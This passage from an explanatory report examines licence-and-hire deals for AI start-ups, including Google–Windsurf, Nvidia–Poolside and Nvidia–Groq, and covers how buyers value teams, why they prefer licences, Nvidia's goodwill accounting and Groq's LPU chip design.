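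Founders in deals like this also have a conflict of interest, because they negotiate the company's licence fee and their own pay with the same buyer, often in the same week. Investors have some protection, because they usually sit on the board and can refuse to approve the licence. The other employees have no board seat and may learn of the deal only after it is signed.

Their shares can also be worth less than the example suggests. Most start-up employees hold options, which let them buy shares at a fixed price. They earn the options gradually, usually over four years, with none in the first year. Until they use an option to buy shares, they are not shareholders and normally have no right to a dividend. In a full purchase, the buyer often replaces unearned options with its own shares or cash. After a licence-and-hire deal, employees who stay at the start-up keep earning options in a company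 that has lost its leaders and perhaps paid out most of its money.

### The Windsurf dispute

OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, a Californian company that makes a coding tool, for a reported $3 billion, but the exclusive negotiating period ended in July 2025 without a completed deal. Google then hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and some of the research staff, and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology. About 40 of Windsurf's roughly 250 employees moved to Google.

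About half of the $2.4 billion reportedly went to investors and half to pay packages for the people Google hired, with much of that second half going to the two founders. Many of the roughly 200 employees who stayed learned they would receive little or nothing. Those who had joined within the past year had not yet earned any shares. If OpenAI had completed its purchase, employees with earned shares would have had a claim on the price.

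Critics, including some prominent investors, accused the founders of abandoning their team. They argued that people accept low salaries at start-ups because everyone expects to share in a sale, and that fewer will accept them if founders can leave with the proceeds. The founders' defenders pointed out that Windsurf kept its product, its customers and reportedly more than $100 million in cash. That was a large sum for 200 people, but it belonged to the company, which needed it for salaries and computing, and no employee could demand a share.

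Three days after Google's deal, Cognition, another maker of coding tools, agreed to buy what was left of Windsurf. It said that every remaining employee would share in the proceeds. It also dropped the one-year waiting period and counted the shares employees had been earning for their work so far as fully earned. The employees did much better than they had expected that weekend, but only because a second buyer chose to offer generous terms, which the deal with Google did not require.

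The critics are right about the structure of the deal, even if Windsurf's founders had few good options once OpenAI's offer lapsed. Google needed the consent of only the board and the people it hired. Licence-and-hire deals can be better for the rest of the staff. At Character.AI, investors reportedly sold their stakes and left the remaining employees owning most of the company. Employees elsewhere could ask in advance for similar protection, such as a clause that makes their options vest early if the founders leave to join a licensee, but most have too little bargaining power to get it.

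### Why buyers choose a licence

Buyers rarely explain why they prefer a licence to a purchase. Four explanations are common, and the evidence for them is uneven.

**Speed.** Hired staff can start work with the buyer within weeks, according to American Action Forum, while an ordinary merger can take months or years. The dates of known deals support this. Google hired Windsurf's leaders on the day OpenAI's deal was reported to have collapsed. AMD needed more than three months to complete its purchase of Taalas, and Nvidia needed about eight months in 2024 to buy Run:ai, an Israeli software company, while competition authorities examined the deal. Such delays hurt buyers because a new generation of models appears every few months and rivals can approach the same engineers. But much of the time saved would have gone to the authorities' review, so it is hard to separate a buyer's wish for speed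 from a wish to avoid review.

**Leaving liabilities behind.** A licensee does not take over the start-up's debts, leases or lawsuits. For a chip company, these may include wafer orders it cannot cancel and promises to support customers for years. AI model companies may face claims over copyright or harm to users. However, a licence does not remove all legal risk. In 2024 the mother of a teenager who had died after using Character.AI sued both the start-up and Google, and in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed the claims against Google to proceed. Google's close ties to Character.AI drew it into the case even though it had not bought the company. Buyers have also long been able to limit such risks by holding back part of the price or buying only selected assets, so liabilities alone don't explain why so many turned to licences after 2024.

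**Tax.** In the United States, a buyer can usually deduct a licence fee over several years and can deduct salaries, but generally can't deduct the price of shares. Sellers tend to pay more tax under this arrangement. The start-up may owe corporate tax on the fee, and its shareholders may owe tax again when they receive the money. If they sold their shares instead, they would pay tax once, and founders and early investors might qualify for an exemption for shares in small companies. Whether the buyer's saving exceeds the sellers' extra tax depends on the start-up's past losses. Tax is the weakest of the four explanations, and no buyer in these deals is known to have given it as its reason.

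**Avoiding merger review.** A purchase above a certain size requires premerger notification in the United States, while a non-exclusive licence combined with hiring usually does not. The timing of the first deals fits the idea that buyers wanted to avoid review. Research cited by American Action Forum found that American authorities challenged five purchases of start-ups between 2011 and 2019, or 2% of all merger challenges, and 14 between 2020 and 2023, or 15.2%. Fourteen is few compared with the number of start-ups sold, but the risk was greater for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia because the authorities were watching them closely. Nvidia abandoned its purchase of the chip designer Arm in 2022 after American regulators sued to stop it.

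Both Republican and Democratic officials think companies have structured deals to avoid antitrust review. Andrew Ferguson, the Republican chair of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US agencies that review mergers, said that companies had tried to escape review because the Biden administration "was trying to block all deals". Two Democratic senators, Warren and Blumenthal (2026), wrote to Nvidia that its agreement with Groq appeared to be structured to evade antitrust scrutiny. All three were judging from outside the companies and had a political point to make. No buyer's internal document has publicly confirmed or ruled out this motive.

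These deals use non-exclusive licences, even though a buyer paying billions of dollars for a technology would normally prefer to be the only one allowed to use it. An exclusive licence looks more like a purchase of assets and is more likely to bring a review, which the buyer may want to avoid. The buyer may also think that the technology is of little use to rivals without the engineers it has just hired.

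AMD bought Taalas and the AI company World Labs outright, whereas Nvidia chose licences for Enfabrica, Groq and Poolside. The two compete for the same kinds of start-ups, but AMD has a much smaller share of the market for AI chips, so it has less to fear from competition authorities. This pattern would make sense if the risk of a competition review affected how buyers structure deals, but two buyers are too few to prove it, and AMD may simply have wanted sole control of Taalas's method.

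Avoiding review cannot be the whole explanation. Google took a licence from HTC and hired a group of its staff in 2017, before the number of challenges rose, and HTC went on selling phones and virtual-reality headsets. A seller that wants to stay in business has its own reason to prefer a licence. Buyers also kept using this kind of deal after the Biden administration left office. They may still have feared a review, or a quick deal limited to the people they wanted may have suited them anyway.

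### Whether Nvidia acquired Poolside

Poolside told its investors in a letter that the deal was "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire". The first claim is correct in the ordinary legal sense, because Nvidia is not buying control of the company and its new stake is small. Poolside keeps the Model Factory and may license it to Nvidia's competitors. Its three founders are also staying, unlike in the deals with Inflection, Character.AI and Windsurf. The Latent Space podcast called it a "reverse-execuhire", because the executives remain and the staff leave.

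Nvidia's deal with Poolside is an acquihire in the usual sense, whether or not the founders move. Poolside's chief executive, Eiso Kant, had said a month earlier that fewer than 115 people worked in its engineering and research teams. If the 109 job offers went to those teams, they covered at least 94% of their members. Nvidia is also licensing the system these people built, so it gets both the team and the legal right to continue its work.

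Poolside's plan to distribute the $6 billion to its investors by the end of 2027 also makes the deal look more like a sale. A company that licenses out a product and means to keep developing it would normally reinvest much of the fee. The $12 billion valuation is the best evidence that a substantial business remains, but it may include the $6 billion due to be paid out, in which case the continuing business is worth only half as much. Nvidia's new shares might even entitle it to part of its own fee, about $460 million if they rank equally with all the others.

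Poolside's founders say they are "not ready to share the updated vision" for the company, but they predict that the most valuable problems for AI will be those that need real-world experiments, such as curing cancer, and that software will become a low-margin business. Poolside therefore appears to be moving away from the work its departing engineers did. Nvidia has not explained why a non-exclusive licence to that work is worth $6 billion.

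## How a buyer puts a price on a start-up with few sales

Buyers usually value a company from its sales or the cash it is likely to produce. Neither method gives a figure near the $17 billion that Nvidia agreed to pay for Groq's technology and staff. Such a price makes sense only as an estimate of what the buyer could earn, or avoid losing, with the start-up's designs and engineers.

### Why the usual methods give low figures

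The quickest method is a multiple of revenue. The buyer divides the value of similar companies by their yearly sales, then multiplies the start-up's sales by the result. At ten times revenue, a start-up with sales of $50 million is worth $500 million. This works fairly well when sales reflect the quality of the product, but a chip company can go years without much revenue whether its chip is good or bad. SoftBank reportedly paid $600 million for Graphcore, about 220 times its 2022 revenue, and Nvidia's $17 billion was about 190 times Groq's estimated 2024 revenue. The multiples were similar, but Graphcore sold for a fifth of its old valuation, while Nvidia paid about two and a half times Groq's.

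A more careful buyer forecasts the cash that the start-up would produce each year as an independent company, then discounts the later years because money received later is worth less than money today. Suppose the same start-up would lose $150 million a year for three years and then have a one-in-five chance of earning $400 million a year for ten years. The expected profit of $800 million exceeds the losses by $350 million. But at a discount rate of 20% a year, which is not unusual for a young company, the start-up is worth about minus $120 million, because the profits come later than the losses and are discounted more.

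Both calculations are based on the start-up as it is, with a small sales force, little bargaining power with chip factories and too little money. A large chip company could change all of that soon after buying it.

### The parts of a bid

A buyer should bid no more than the extra money it expects to earn by having the start-up's team and technology.

The time a deal saves is often the largest part of the price. If a buyer could design a similar chip by 2029 and the start-up's team can deliver one in 2027, the deal brings two extra years of sales. The buyer should count only the profit those sales add, after subtracting what its existing products lose to the new chip. In August 2026 Nvidia announced that Groq 3 LPX, its inference accelerator based on Groq's technology, was in full production, eight months after it licensed that technology. Starting from nothing would have taken much longer.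 But outsiders don't know whether Nvidia was already developing a similar chip, so they can't tell how much time the deal saved.

The development cost that the buyer avoids is easier to estimate and usually much smaller. Taalas had raised $219 million. Even if repeating its work would have cost AMD twice that amount, the saving would explain less than a third of the $1.5 billion that AMD is certain to pay.

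A buyer may also fear that a rival will get the team. The value of preventing this is the expected damage multiplied by the chance that the rival would otherwise have made the deal. Keeping a team from competitors can be profitable for the buyer even when it is bad for everyone else. Rivals are often interested in the same start-ups. Meta was talking to Untether AI before AMD hired its engineers. Eliyan, whose technology speeds up communication between the chips inside an AI system, has attracted takeover interest and held early talks with the chip designer Arm, according to The Information's *Networking Startup Eliyan Draws Takeover Interest, Held Early Talks With Arm*.

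Finally, the buyer gets the option to decide later whether to drop the design or use it more widely. Suppose that adapting the chip for cars has a one-in-four chance of gaining $2 billion and otherwise loses $2 billion. A buyer that had to commit immediately would lose $1 billion on average. If a $100 million test chip could reveal the outcome first, the buyer would go ahead only in the good case and would gain $400 million on average. The conditional part of AMD's price for Taalas gives AMD similar protection.

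The buyer has to weigh these gains against the risk that engineers will leave, since each departure makes the product less likely to work. It also has to pay for integration, which can include moving the design to another factory process and rewriting the compiler.

Legal risk is harder to price. Qualcomm, the phone chip company, bought the processor start-up Nuvia for $1.4 billion in 2021. The next year Arm sued, arguing that Nuvia's licences to use Arm's technology did not pass to Qualcomm. Qualcomm largely won at trial in December 2024, but it had spent more than two years at risk of losing the right to use designs it had paid for.

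### A worked example

Suppose that a large chip company is considering the start-up with $50 million in revenue. The figures below are invented and, for simplicity, undiscounted.

| Part of the bid | Assumption | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier product | $4 billion in extra profit a year, two years sooner, with a 50% chance of working | $4.0 billion |
| Development cost avoided | Average saving | $0.5 billion |
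| Loss to a rival avoided | The deal removes a 20% chance of losing $5 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Integration | Cost of moving the designs and the staff | −$0.5 billion |
| **Highest sensible bid** | | **$5.0 billion** |

The 50% chance already allows for departures and legal trouble. The table leaves out the option to extend the design, which would add some value. The bid is ten times the $0.5 billion that the revenue multiple gives. The calculation does not use the start-up's revenue, so the buyer could reasonably offer the same amount if there were none.

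Two inputs largely determine the result: how much time the buyer saves and how likely the product is to work.

| Time saved | 25% chance of working | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | $1.5 billion | $2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| One year | $2 billion | $3 billion | $4 billion |
| Two years | $3 billion | $5 billion | $7 billion |

Halving either input takes $2 billion off the original bid, whereas doubling the saving in development costs adds only $0.5 billion. The inputs that matter most are also the hardest to check. The people best placed to estimate them are the start-up's founders, who want a high price, and the buyer's own chip managers, who may want the team. A manager can raise the valuation from $3 billion to $7 billion by being more optimistic about a design that no customer has used on a large scale.

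### Why the same team is worth more to a larger seller

A better chip earns more for a company that can sell more units. Nvidia had revenue of $216 billion in its 2026 financial year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). AMD had about a sixth as much in 2025, $34.6 billion, according to its *2025 Annual Report*.

Suppose a company one-sixth the size of the buyer in the example considers buying the same start-up. If the chip raises its profit by the same percentage, the smaller company gains about $0.64 billion a year, compared with $4 billion for the larger one. The damage a rival could do also shrinks in proportion, but the development saving and the integration cost stay the same, so the smaller company's highest bid is about $0.8 billion. The larger company probably also has a better chance of getting the chip to market.

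A start-up's team may be worth more to a challenger than to the market leader, even though the challenger is smaller, if the leader would have kept its customers anyway. When the leader sells an inference chip to a customer who would otherwise have bought its GPUs, much of the income replaces GPU sales. If a challenger sells the same chip to that customer, all of the income is new.

Actual prices only loosely fit the idea that bids grow with the buyer's size. Nvidia paid about 8% of its annual revenue for Groq's technology and staff, and the most AMD could pay for Taalas is also about 8% of AMD's 2025 revenue. But AMD later paid 24% for World Labs, which makes AI models rather than chips.

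### Who keeps the surplus

The $5 billion in the example is the most the buyer should pay, and a good negotiator would pay less. The start-up's owners should refuse anything below what they could get without the deal. The difference between those two figures is surplus, and how the two sides divide it depends mostly on their alternatives.

If the only other bidder is the smaller company, the larger one can win with slightly more than $0.8 billion and keep nearly all the surplus. If another large company would pay up to $4 billion, the winner has to pay more than that, and the start-up's owners get most of the surplus. The price therefore depends more on the second-highest bidder than on the winner's own calculation, which is one reason outsiders can infer so little from it about what the buyer thinks the technology is worth.

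A buyer can also take a minority stake in a start-up instead of acquiring it. Nvidia plans to invest in d-Matrix, an inference rival that investors valued at $2 billion in late 2025, according to The Information's *Nvidia to Invest in Chip Rival d-Matrix as Its Challengers Choose Partnership*. The investment is part of an effort to make Nvidia's technology compatible with rivals' chips. A buyer has little reason to pay for the whole team if a minority stake provides most of what it wants.

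A strong team that can raise money doesn't need to sell cheaply. Nuvacore, started by former Apple chip engineers to design processors for AI, is raising more than $200 million at a valuation of $2.2 billion (Fried, 2026, *Ex-Apple chip vets hit $2.2 billion valuation in new venture*). Any buyer would have to offer the founders and investors more than that valuation.

Untether AI, by contrast, was running out of money, so it could not wait for an auction even though two companies were interested.

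SambaNova, an inference chip company in Palo Alto, shows how quickly bargaining power can shift between buyer and seller. In October 2025 its bankers were sounding out buyers, and Bloomberg's *Intel Is Said to Be in Talks to Buy Chip Startup SambaNova* (2025) reported that any deal would probably value the company below the $5 billion set in its 2021 funding round. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, was also SambaNova's chairman. The talks later reached a price of about $1.6 billion including debt, according to RTTNews, but SambaNova had signed preliminary terms with other investors, so it did not have to accept.

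By January 2026 Intel's talks to buy SambaNova had stalled, and the start-up was seeking $300 million to $500 million from investors, according to Bloomberg's *SambaNova Said to Seek Funding After Intel Takeover Talks Stall* (2026). SambaNova raised $350 million in February. In July it raised another $1 billion from investors including Intel's own venture arm, according to Deutscher's *Inference chip startup SambaNova valued at $11B in $1B funding round* (2026). The July round valued SambaNova at $11 billion, nearly seven times the price Intel had discussed.

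Between the two valuations, Nvidia made its deal with Groq on 24 December, and in February SambaNova introduced a chip that it says handles over three times as much work as Nvidia's B200 processor. The effects of these two events are hard to separate. The valuations also measure different things, because a funding valuation prices every share like the newest ones, which usually carry better rights. But this difference is far too small to explain the gap, and SambaNova's owners gained a great deal on paper from not having to sell in 2025.

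### What buyers have paid

The table gives the known figures for chip deals since 2016. An "r" marks a press report or an outside estimate, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Start-up, buyer and year | Price | Last private valuation | Money raised | Yearly revenue | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nervana, Intel, 2016 | About $400 million (r) | – | About $25 million (r) | – | 48 (r) |
| Habana Labs, Intel, 2019 | About $2 billion | – | About $120 million (r) | – | About 150 (r) |
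| Nuvia, Qualcomm, 2021 | $1.4 billion | – | About $290 million | None; no product yet | – |
| Graphcore, SoftBank, 2024 | About $600 million (r) | $2.8 billion (2020) | Over $700 million | $2.7 million (2022) | 494, after cuts |
| Untether AI, AMD, 2025 (team only) | Under $100 million (r) | – | $152 million | – | – |
| Enfabrica, Nvidia, 2025 (licence and hiring) | Over $900 million (r) | – | At least $240 million | – | – |
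| Groq, Nvidia, 2025 (licence and hiring) | $17 billion | $6.9 billion (2025) | About $1.8 billion (r) | About $90 million (2024, r) | – |
| Taalas, AMD, 2026 | About $2.9 billion, up to $1.4 billion of it conditional | – | $219 million | – | – |
| Hailo, Microchip, 2026 | Undisclosed | $1 billion (2021) | $344 million | – | – |

Rescues and deals at large premiums sometimes happen within months of each other. Intel paid roughly 16 times what investors had put into Nervana and Habana, and Nvidia paid about nine times what they had put into Groq. The deals for Graphcore and Untether AI brought in less than investors had put into them. Start-ups in both groups had weak revenue, but the expensive ones had a buyer with a large business to improve, and enough money or enough bidders to hold out for a higher price.

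The table makes the average deal look better than it is, because companies rarely publish a low price. Peddie (2026), in *Microchip acquires edge AI leader Hailo*, counts 181 companies that make AI processors, of which 25 have been bought and two have shut down. Hailo, an Israeli company that makes AI chips for cameras, cars and factory equipment, had more than 100 customers and was last valued at $1 billion. Yet Microchip said that the purchase had no material effect on its results, so it probably paid far less than that.

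Reported prices also need caution. Press reports put Nvidia's deal with Groq at $20 billion, $3 billion more than the figure in Nvidia's accounts. In June 2026 Qualcomm was reportedly discussing buying Tenstorrent, a maker of AI processors, for $8 billion to $10 billion (Shilov, 2026, *Qualcomm mulls taking over Jim Keller's Tenstorrent, report claims*). This was far above Tenstorrent's last valuation (TMTPost, *高通洽谈收购Tenstorrent，补强人工智能芯片研发实力*). Three weeks later Tenstorrent's chief executive, Jim Keller, publicly denied any such deal (TechNews, 2026, *傳高通百億美元收購 Tenstorrent*).

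### Price per engineer

Commentators often divide the price of a deal by the number of people who move. Nvidia's licence fee for Poolside comes to about $55 million for each of its 109 job offers. The same calculation gives about $8 million per person for Nervana, $1.2 million for Graphcore, and about $500,000 for the roughly 2,000 HTC employees Google took on after its 2017 deal.

None of these figures is the amount an engineer received. They also give the designs no value and every employee the same value. Graphcore's 494 employees included sales and office staff, while Nvidia chose which people at Poolside to make offers to.

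Price per engineer is more useful when the buyer compares it with the cost of ordinary hiring. Suppose Nvidia could hire each of the 109 people for $2 million a year and keep them for four years, for a total of about $870 million. The other $5.1 billion of the fee would then have to reflect the value of the software, the time saved by moving the whole team at once, or the harm a competitor could have done with it.

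### Whether buyers overpay

Nvidia could afford the $17 billion for Groq whether or not the price was too high. It earned about $43 billion in the quarter before its annual report came out, according to Fortune (2026), so the price was about five weeks' profit. Its spending on shares in private companies rose from $1.5 billion to $17.5 billion in a year, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026). Managers with that much cash face little pressure to argue over a billion dollars, which is the simplest argument that buyers overpay, but a careful company with the same profits might have bid just as much.

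High share prices may have a similar effect. AMD paid for World Labs entirely in its own shares, worth about $8.2 billion, according to Telecompaper's *AMD completes World Labs takeover*. If a fifth of that value came from the market overvaluing AMD, the shares were worth about $6.6 billion, and the sellers bore part of the loss. Payment in shares can therefore make a price look higher than it is. This cannot explain Groq's price, which Nvidia is paying in cash.

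Fear of missing out is a more convincing reason. When several companies bid for an untested technology, the one with the highest estimate of its value tends to win, and that estimate may well be too high. After the Groq deal, the analyst Karl Freund told Goldman that he expected d-Matrix's next funding round to be at a much higher valuation. Murphy, the investor at Menlo Ventures, said it was hard to tell which companies had something significant and which were simply rising with the market.

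Nvidia, the largest seller of GPUs, valued a different chip design at $17 billion when it licensed one from another company. Sid Sheth, d-Matrix's chief executive, took this as confirmation that the approach works. The deal did not make other start-ups' chips any faster, but some increase in the value of similar companies was reasonable. An increase from $1.6 billion to $11 billion in well under a year is harder to justify by the deal alone.

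Intel's purchases of Nervana and Habana, for about $2.4 billion in total, are the best evidence that large buyers make expensive mistakes, but correctly priced bids could also have led to two failures. Intel bought Nervana in 2016 and stopped work on Nervana's chips in early 2020, soon after buying Habana. Habana's Gaudi chips then took little market share from Nvidia. In the worked example, the product has only a 50% chance of working, so a buyer that made two such bids at the right price would still see both fail a quarter of the time.

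A few successes could also pay for many failures. Amazon bought the Israeli chip company Annapurna Labs in 2015 for a reported $350 million, and its engineers later designed the processors and AI accelerators that Amazon now uses throughout its cloud. Annapurna and Nervana are both easy examples to choose in hindsight. A fair test would compare the cost and profit of every such purchase, but buyers don't publish the profit.

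Write-downs, in which a company records in its accounts that something it bought has lost value, are a limited guide to whether an acquihire was worth its price. Much of that price is usually recorded as goodwill, which accountants test for a whole division at a time. If Groq's technology fails while Nvidia's other AI chips sell well, Nvidia may never have to write anything down. Nvidia's share price is not a much better guide. The company was worth more than $4 trillion when it made the deal, so losing the entire $17 billion would have moved its shares by less than half a percent.

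Outsiders can at least estimate how much profit Groq's design would have to add to justify the price. At the rate of that $43 billion quarter, Nvidia earns $172 billion a year. If the design had a 50% chance of success, it would have to add about 10% to Nvidia's profit for two years, or 5% for four years, to earn back the price. That would be a demanding target for one product line, particularly one that may take sales from Nvidia's own GPUs. The estimate leaves out any benefit from keeping the team away from rivals. The price looks high but defensible, because the required percentage falls as Nvidia grows, and its revenue reached $96.2 billion in a single quarter by August 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier.

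Poolside's price is harder to defend. Nvidia gives its Nemotron models away, so it can earn money from better models only indirectly, mainly through higher demand for its chips. The non-exclusive licence also limits how much Nvidia can keep from rivals. As TNW reports, Nvidia had already committed up to $1 billion to Poolside in October 2025, so it may get back more of the fee than its newest shares alone would bring. That would lower Nvidia's real cost, but it wouldn't explain the price. Unless the Model Factory saves Nvidia far more time than anyone has shown, $6 billion was probably too much.

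## The Nvidia–Groq deal in detail

Nvidia gave the Groq deal one line in its February 2026 results announcement, describing it as a non-exclusive licensing agreement "to accelerate AI inference at global scale". It disclosed much more in Note 2 of its *2026 Annual Report*, a single paragraph covering the price, what Nvidia received and how it accounted for both.

### The price and the two assets

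Nvidia paid $13.0 billion when the deal closed in December 2025 and promised another $4 billion within a year. The $4 billion includes a little interest, because Nvidia was in effect borrowing from Groq. Excluding future interest, Nvidia owed $3.9 billion in late January 2026. Nvidia recorded two assets from the deal.

| What Nvidia gave | Amount | What Nvidia recorded | Amount | Share of the price |
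|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash at closing | $13.0 billion | Goodwill | $14.4 billion | 85% |
| Debt to Groq | $3.9 billion | Developed technology | $2.5 billion | 15% |
| **Total** | **$16.9 billion** | **Total** | **$16.9 billion** | **100%** |

Nvidia has since paid most of the debt. In its report for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia (2026) said it had paid Groq a further $2.9 billion since January and still owed about $1 billion.

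A company may record new goodwill only when it acquires a business, and Nvidia bought no shares in Groq. But American accounting rules define a business by what it can do, not by the deal's legal form. A set of assets with no sales can qualify if it comes with an organised team that can turn those assets into a product. Nvidia must first check whether substantially all of the value it acquired, which accountants usually read as about 90%, lies in one identifiable asset or a group of similar ones. If it does, Nvidia has bought assets and not a business. The licensed technology was only 15% of the Groq price, and it came with engineers who knew how to develop it.

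This classification greatly affects Nvidia's reported profit. The $2.5 billion of technology reduces profit by about $500 million a year over a five-year life, while the goodwill doesn't reduce profit unless Nvidia writes it down. If the deal had not counted as the purchase of a business, Nvidia would have had to divide the whole $16.9 billion among the technology, the workforce and any other assets it could identify. Writing all of that off over five years would have reduced profit by about $3.4 billion a year.

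Nvidia's cash flow statement lists Groq on a separate line from the $1.5 billion Nvidia spent on "acquisitions". This accounting does not determine whether Nvidia acquired Groq under competition law, which has its own tests for what counts as an acquisition.

### Why the engineers became goodwill

A buyer can record an asset separately from goodwill if it could sell or license the asset on its own, or if it holds the asset under a contract or another legal right. Nvidia can't sell its engineers, and most of them can resign when they like. Accounting rules therefore require a buyer to include an acquired workforce in goodwill, however carefully it has valued that workforce.

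Nvidia valued Groq's technology at $2.5 billion, subtracted that from the price and recorded the remaining $14.4 billion as goodwill. It attributed the goodwill "primarily" to the workforce and the future development of the technology, without saying how much belonged to each. The $14.4 billion must also include the value of the time Nvidia saved, the profit it expects from selling Groq's designs to its own customers, any benefit from weakening a competitor, and any overpayment. The Groq deal accounts for about 69% of all the goodwill Nvidia held in January 2026.

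### What the cost of recreating a technology leaves out

Nvidia valued the technology by estimating what it would cost to recreate. An appraiser using this method typically estimates how many engineers and years the work would take, multiplies them by current pay, and adds the cost of design software, test chips and overheads. Many appraisers also add a normal profit for the developer. Nvidia has not published its calculation.

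The method suits a technology with few past sales on which to base a forecast. But cost can be a poor guide to value, because a design that costs $2.5 billion to recreate might earn its owner $20 billion or nothing. The method also captures little of the value of having the design now rather than in three years.

That omission matters for Groq. Nvidia introduced its Groq-based product less than three months after the deal, so Groq's engineers must have done most of the work before they changed employers. A nearly finished chip in a fast-growing market was probably worth more to Nvidia than the cost of designing it again. But existing technology would have to be worth about $8.5 billion, more than three times the recorded figure, to account for half of the price.

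### What tax-deductible goodwill is worth

Nvidia can deduct the Groq goodwill from its taxable income, which it could not do with the price of shares. American tax law spreads such deductions evenly over 15 years. For $14.4 billion of goodwill, the deduction is $960 million a year, which saves Nvidia about $200 million annually at the 21% federal rate. If the technology gets the same treatment, the total saving on both over 15 years is about $3.5 billion, worth about $2 billion today at a discount rate of 8%.

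But Groq probably owed corporate tax on the fee. If it deducted past losses of $3.3 billion, the highest published figure for the money it had raised, tax on the rest of the fee would be about $2.9 billion. Payments to staff for their share options may have reduced that bill. Even so, the two sides together probably saved little or no tax by choosing a licence, so tax is unlikely to be why they chose it.

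### How large the price was

The multiple of about 2.5 times Groq's September 2025 valuation slightly understates the shareholders' gain, because the $6.9 billion valuation covered the whole company, and they kept their shares and the cloud business after the deal.

Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that Groq had raised about $3.3 billion, compared with the $1.8 billion estimate used earlier. The difference equals Groq's $1.5 billion agreement with Saudi Arabia, so the higher figure may include it. Based on the higher figure, Nvidia paid about five times what investors had put in, rather than the nine times implied by the lower one.

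The $17 billion price was 11% of Nvidia's gross profit (revenue minus the cost of making the products) in the financial year of the deal. Gross profit that year was $153.5 billion, so the price equalled about 40 days' worth. Nvidia paid almost as much for one team and one licence as the $18.5 billion it spent on all its own research and development that year. Nvidia has grown since then. At the margin that it reported for the quarter to October 2026, it earned $17 billion of gross profit about every 18 days.

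### The missing $3 billion

CNBC first reported the $20 billion figure in a story still available as an MSNBC repost, *Nvidia buying AI chip startup Groq's assets for about $20 billion*. Alex Davis, whose investment firm Disruptive had led Groq's latest funding round, told CNBC that Nvidia was getting all of Groq's assets except the cloud business. Nvidia's annual report contradicts this by describing a licence, which leaves ownership with Groq.

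Pay for the employees who moved may account for much of the gap. People close to the deal told Axios that about 90% of Groq's employees were joining Nvidia. These employees would receive cash for the Groq shares they had already earned. Nvidia would gradually replace their unearned shares with its own, at a rate that valued Groq at $20 billion. Like other retention pay, these Nvidia shares would not count towards the purchase price in Nvidia's accounts.

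Neither company has confirmed this explanation. It accounts for the full $3 billion only if unearned shares made up about 15% of Groq, which is high for a nine-year-old company. About 50 of the employees were to get cash immediately for their unearned shares as well, and Nvidia may have counted some of that as pay. Nvidia granted $9.4 billion in share awards across the company that year, enough to include $3 billion for Groq's staff, but it did not report their awards separately. The $20 billion may instead have been a valuation of all of Groq, including the cash and the cloud business that stayed with Groq.

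Employees got much more generous terms than in Google's original deal for Windsurf. Those who stayed at Groq were also paid for the shares they had earned and received a financial interest in the continuing company. Groq dropped the usual one-year wait before recent hires earn shares, both for those leaving and for those staying. Axios reported that most shareholders would get about 85% of their money at once, another 10% in mid-2026 and the rest at the end of that year.

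### Why Groq's chip responds quickly

Groq calls its processor a language processing unit, or LPU. It is fast because of where it stores the model's weights, which the hardware has to read again for every token (a word or piece of a word) it generates. A GPU stores the weights in separate memory chips beside the processor, while an LPU stores them in SRAM, a fast type of memory built into the processor. The weights travel a shorter distance, and the chip can read from many small blocks of memory at once. Groq advertised a reading speed of 80,000 gigabytes a second for its first chip, compared with perhaps 3,200 for fast memory outside a processor.

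SRAM takes up so much silicon that the version of the chip Nvidia sells holds only 500 megabytes, according to CBINEWS's *推理芯片初创公司Groq融资6.5亿美元，加速云平台扩张* (2026). A model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each needs at least 32 such chips, and one with 70 billion needs at least 280. Each chip stores a slice of the model, does its part of the arithmetic and passes the result on.

With so many chips sharing one model, the links between them can become the slowest part of the system. Nvidia's version has 92 links per chip, each carrying 112 gigabits a second. Groq's compiler also plans the traffic in advance, including when each number should arrive, so the chips spend little time waiting for one another. This works only if the chips' clocks agree, so the chip corrects any drift between them.

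This arrangement suits customers who will pay for speed but is a poor fit for those who mainly want low costs, because running a single copy of a large model takes dozens or hundreds of chips. The chips' small memory also has to hold working data for every user's conversation. A modern GPU has hundreds of times as much memory and can serve many users each time it reads the model's weights.

Nvidia's GPUs were therefore strong at training models, reading long inputs and serving many people at a low cost per answer, but less good at generating text quickly for one user. AI agents have made that weakness matter more. An agent works through a task in hundreds or thousands of steps, reading files, running code and checking the results, and most steps have to wait for the one before. If a task takes 1,000 steps of 200 tokens each, generating the text takes nearly 17 minutes at 200 tokens a second,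 but about one minute at 3,400 tokens a second.

### Groq 3 LPX

Nvidia's product, the Groq 3 LPX, is a rack of up to 256 LPUs that works alongside Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, according to CBINEWS's *英伟达专用推理加速器Groq 3 LPX全面投产，为AI智能体提速* (2026). The GPUs read the request and the material accumulated during the task, and the LPUs then do most of the work of generating the answer. The 256 chips have 128 gigabytes of SRAM in total, so even a full rack can't hold a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each. To fit such a model, operators can store the weights in a more compact form or connect more racks.

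Nvidia says LPX is meant to complement its GPUs, not replace them, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达宣布Groq 3 LPX全面投产* (2026). Groq had sold the LPU as an alternative to the GPU. A customer who buys LPX to use with Vera Rubin buys both kinds of chip, so LPX should take fewer sales from Nvidia's GPUs than an independent Groq might have.

The best published speed for LPX is 3,400 tokens a second, in a benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The test used Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, with 100,000 tokens of context, which is the text a model has to take into account. This was a record for that model, and Nvidia says LPX can respond up to four times as fast as recent competing systems. But Gemma 4 31B has 31 billion weights, far fewer than the largest models, and the speed alone is not enough to work out how many people a rack can serve or what each answer costs. Nvidia announced much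 larger efficiency gains at the same time, of up to 30 times as much work per megawatt, but those are for its new GPU system compared with the previous one.

Nvidia announced full production of LPX in August 2026 at Hot Chips, a conference for processor designers. The cloud company Nebius was the first customer to commit to LPX, which it plans to use in its inference service, Token Factory. Full production means that factories are making the product in volume, but it is weak evidence of demand. LPX sales would also be hard to see in Nvidia's results, because even $1 billion of them would be less than 1% of its data-centre revenue, which was $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026.

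### Groq after the deal

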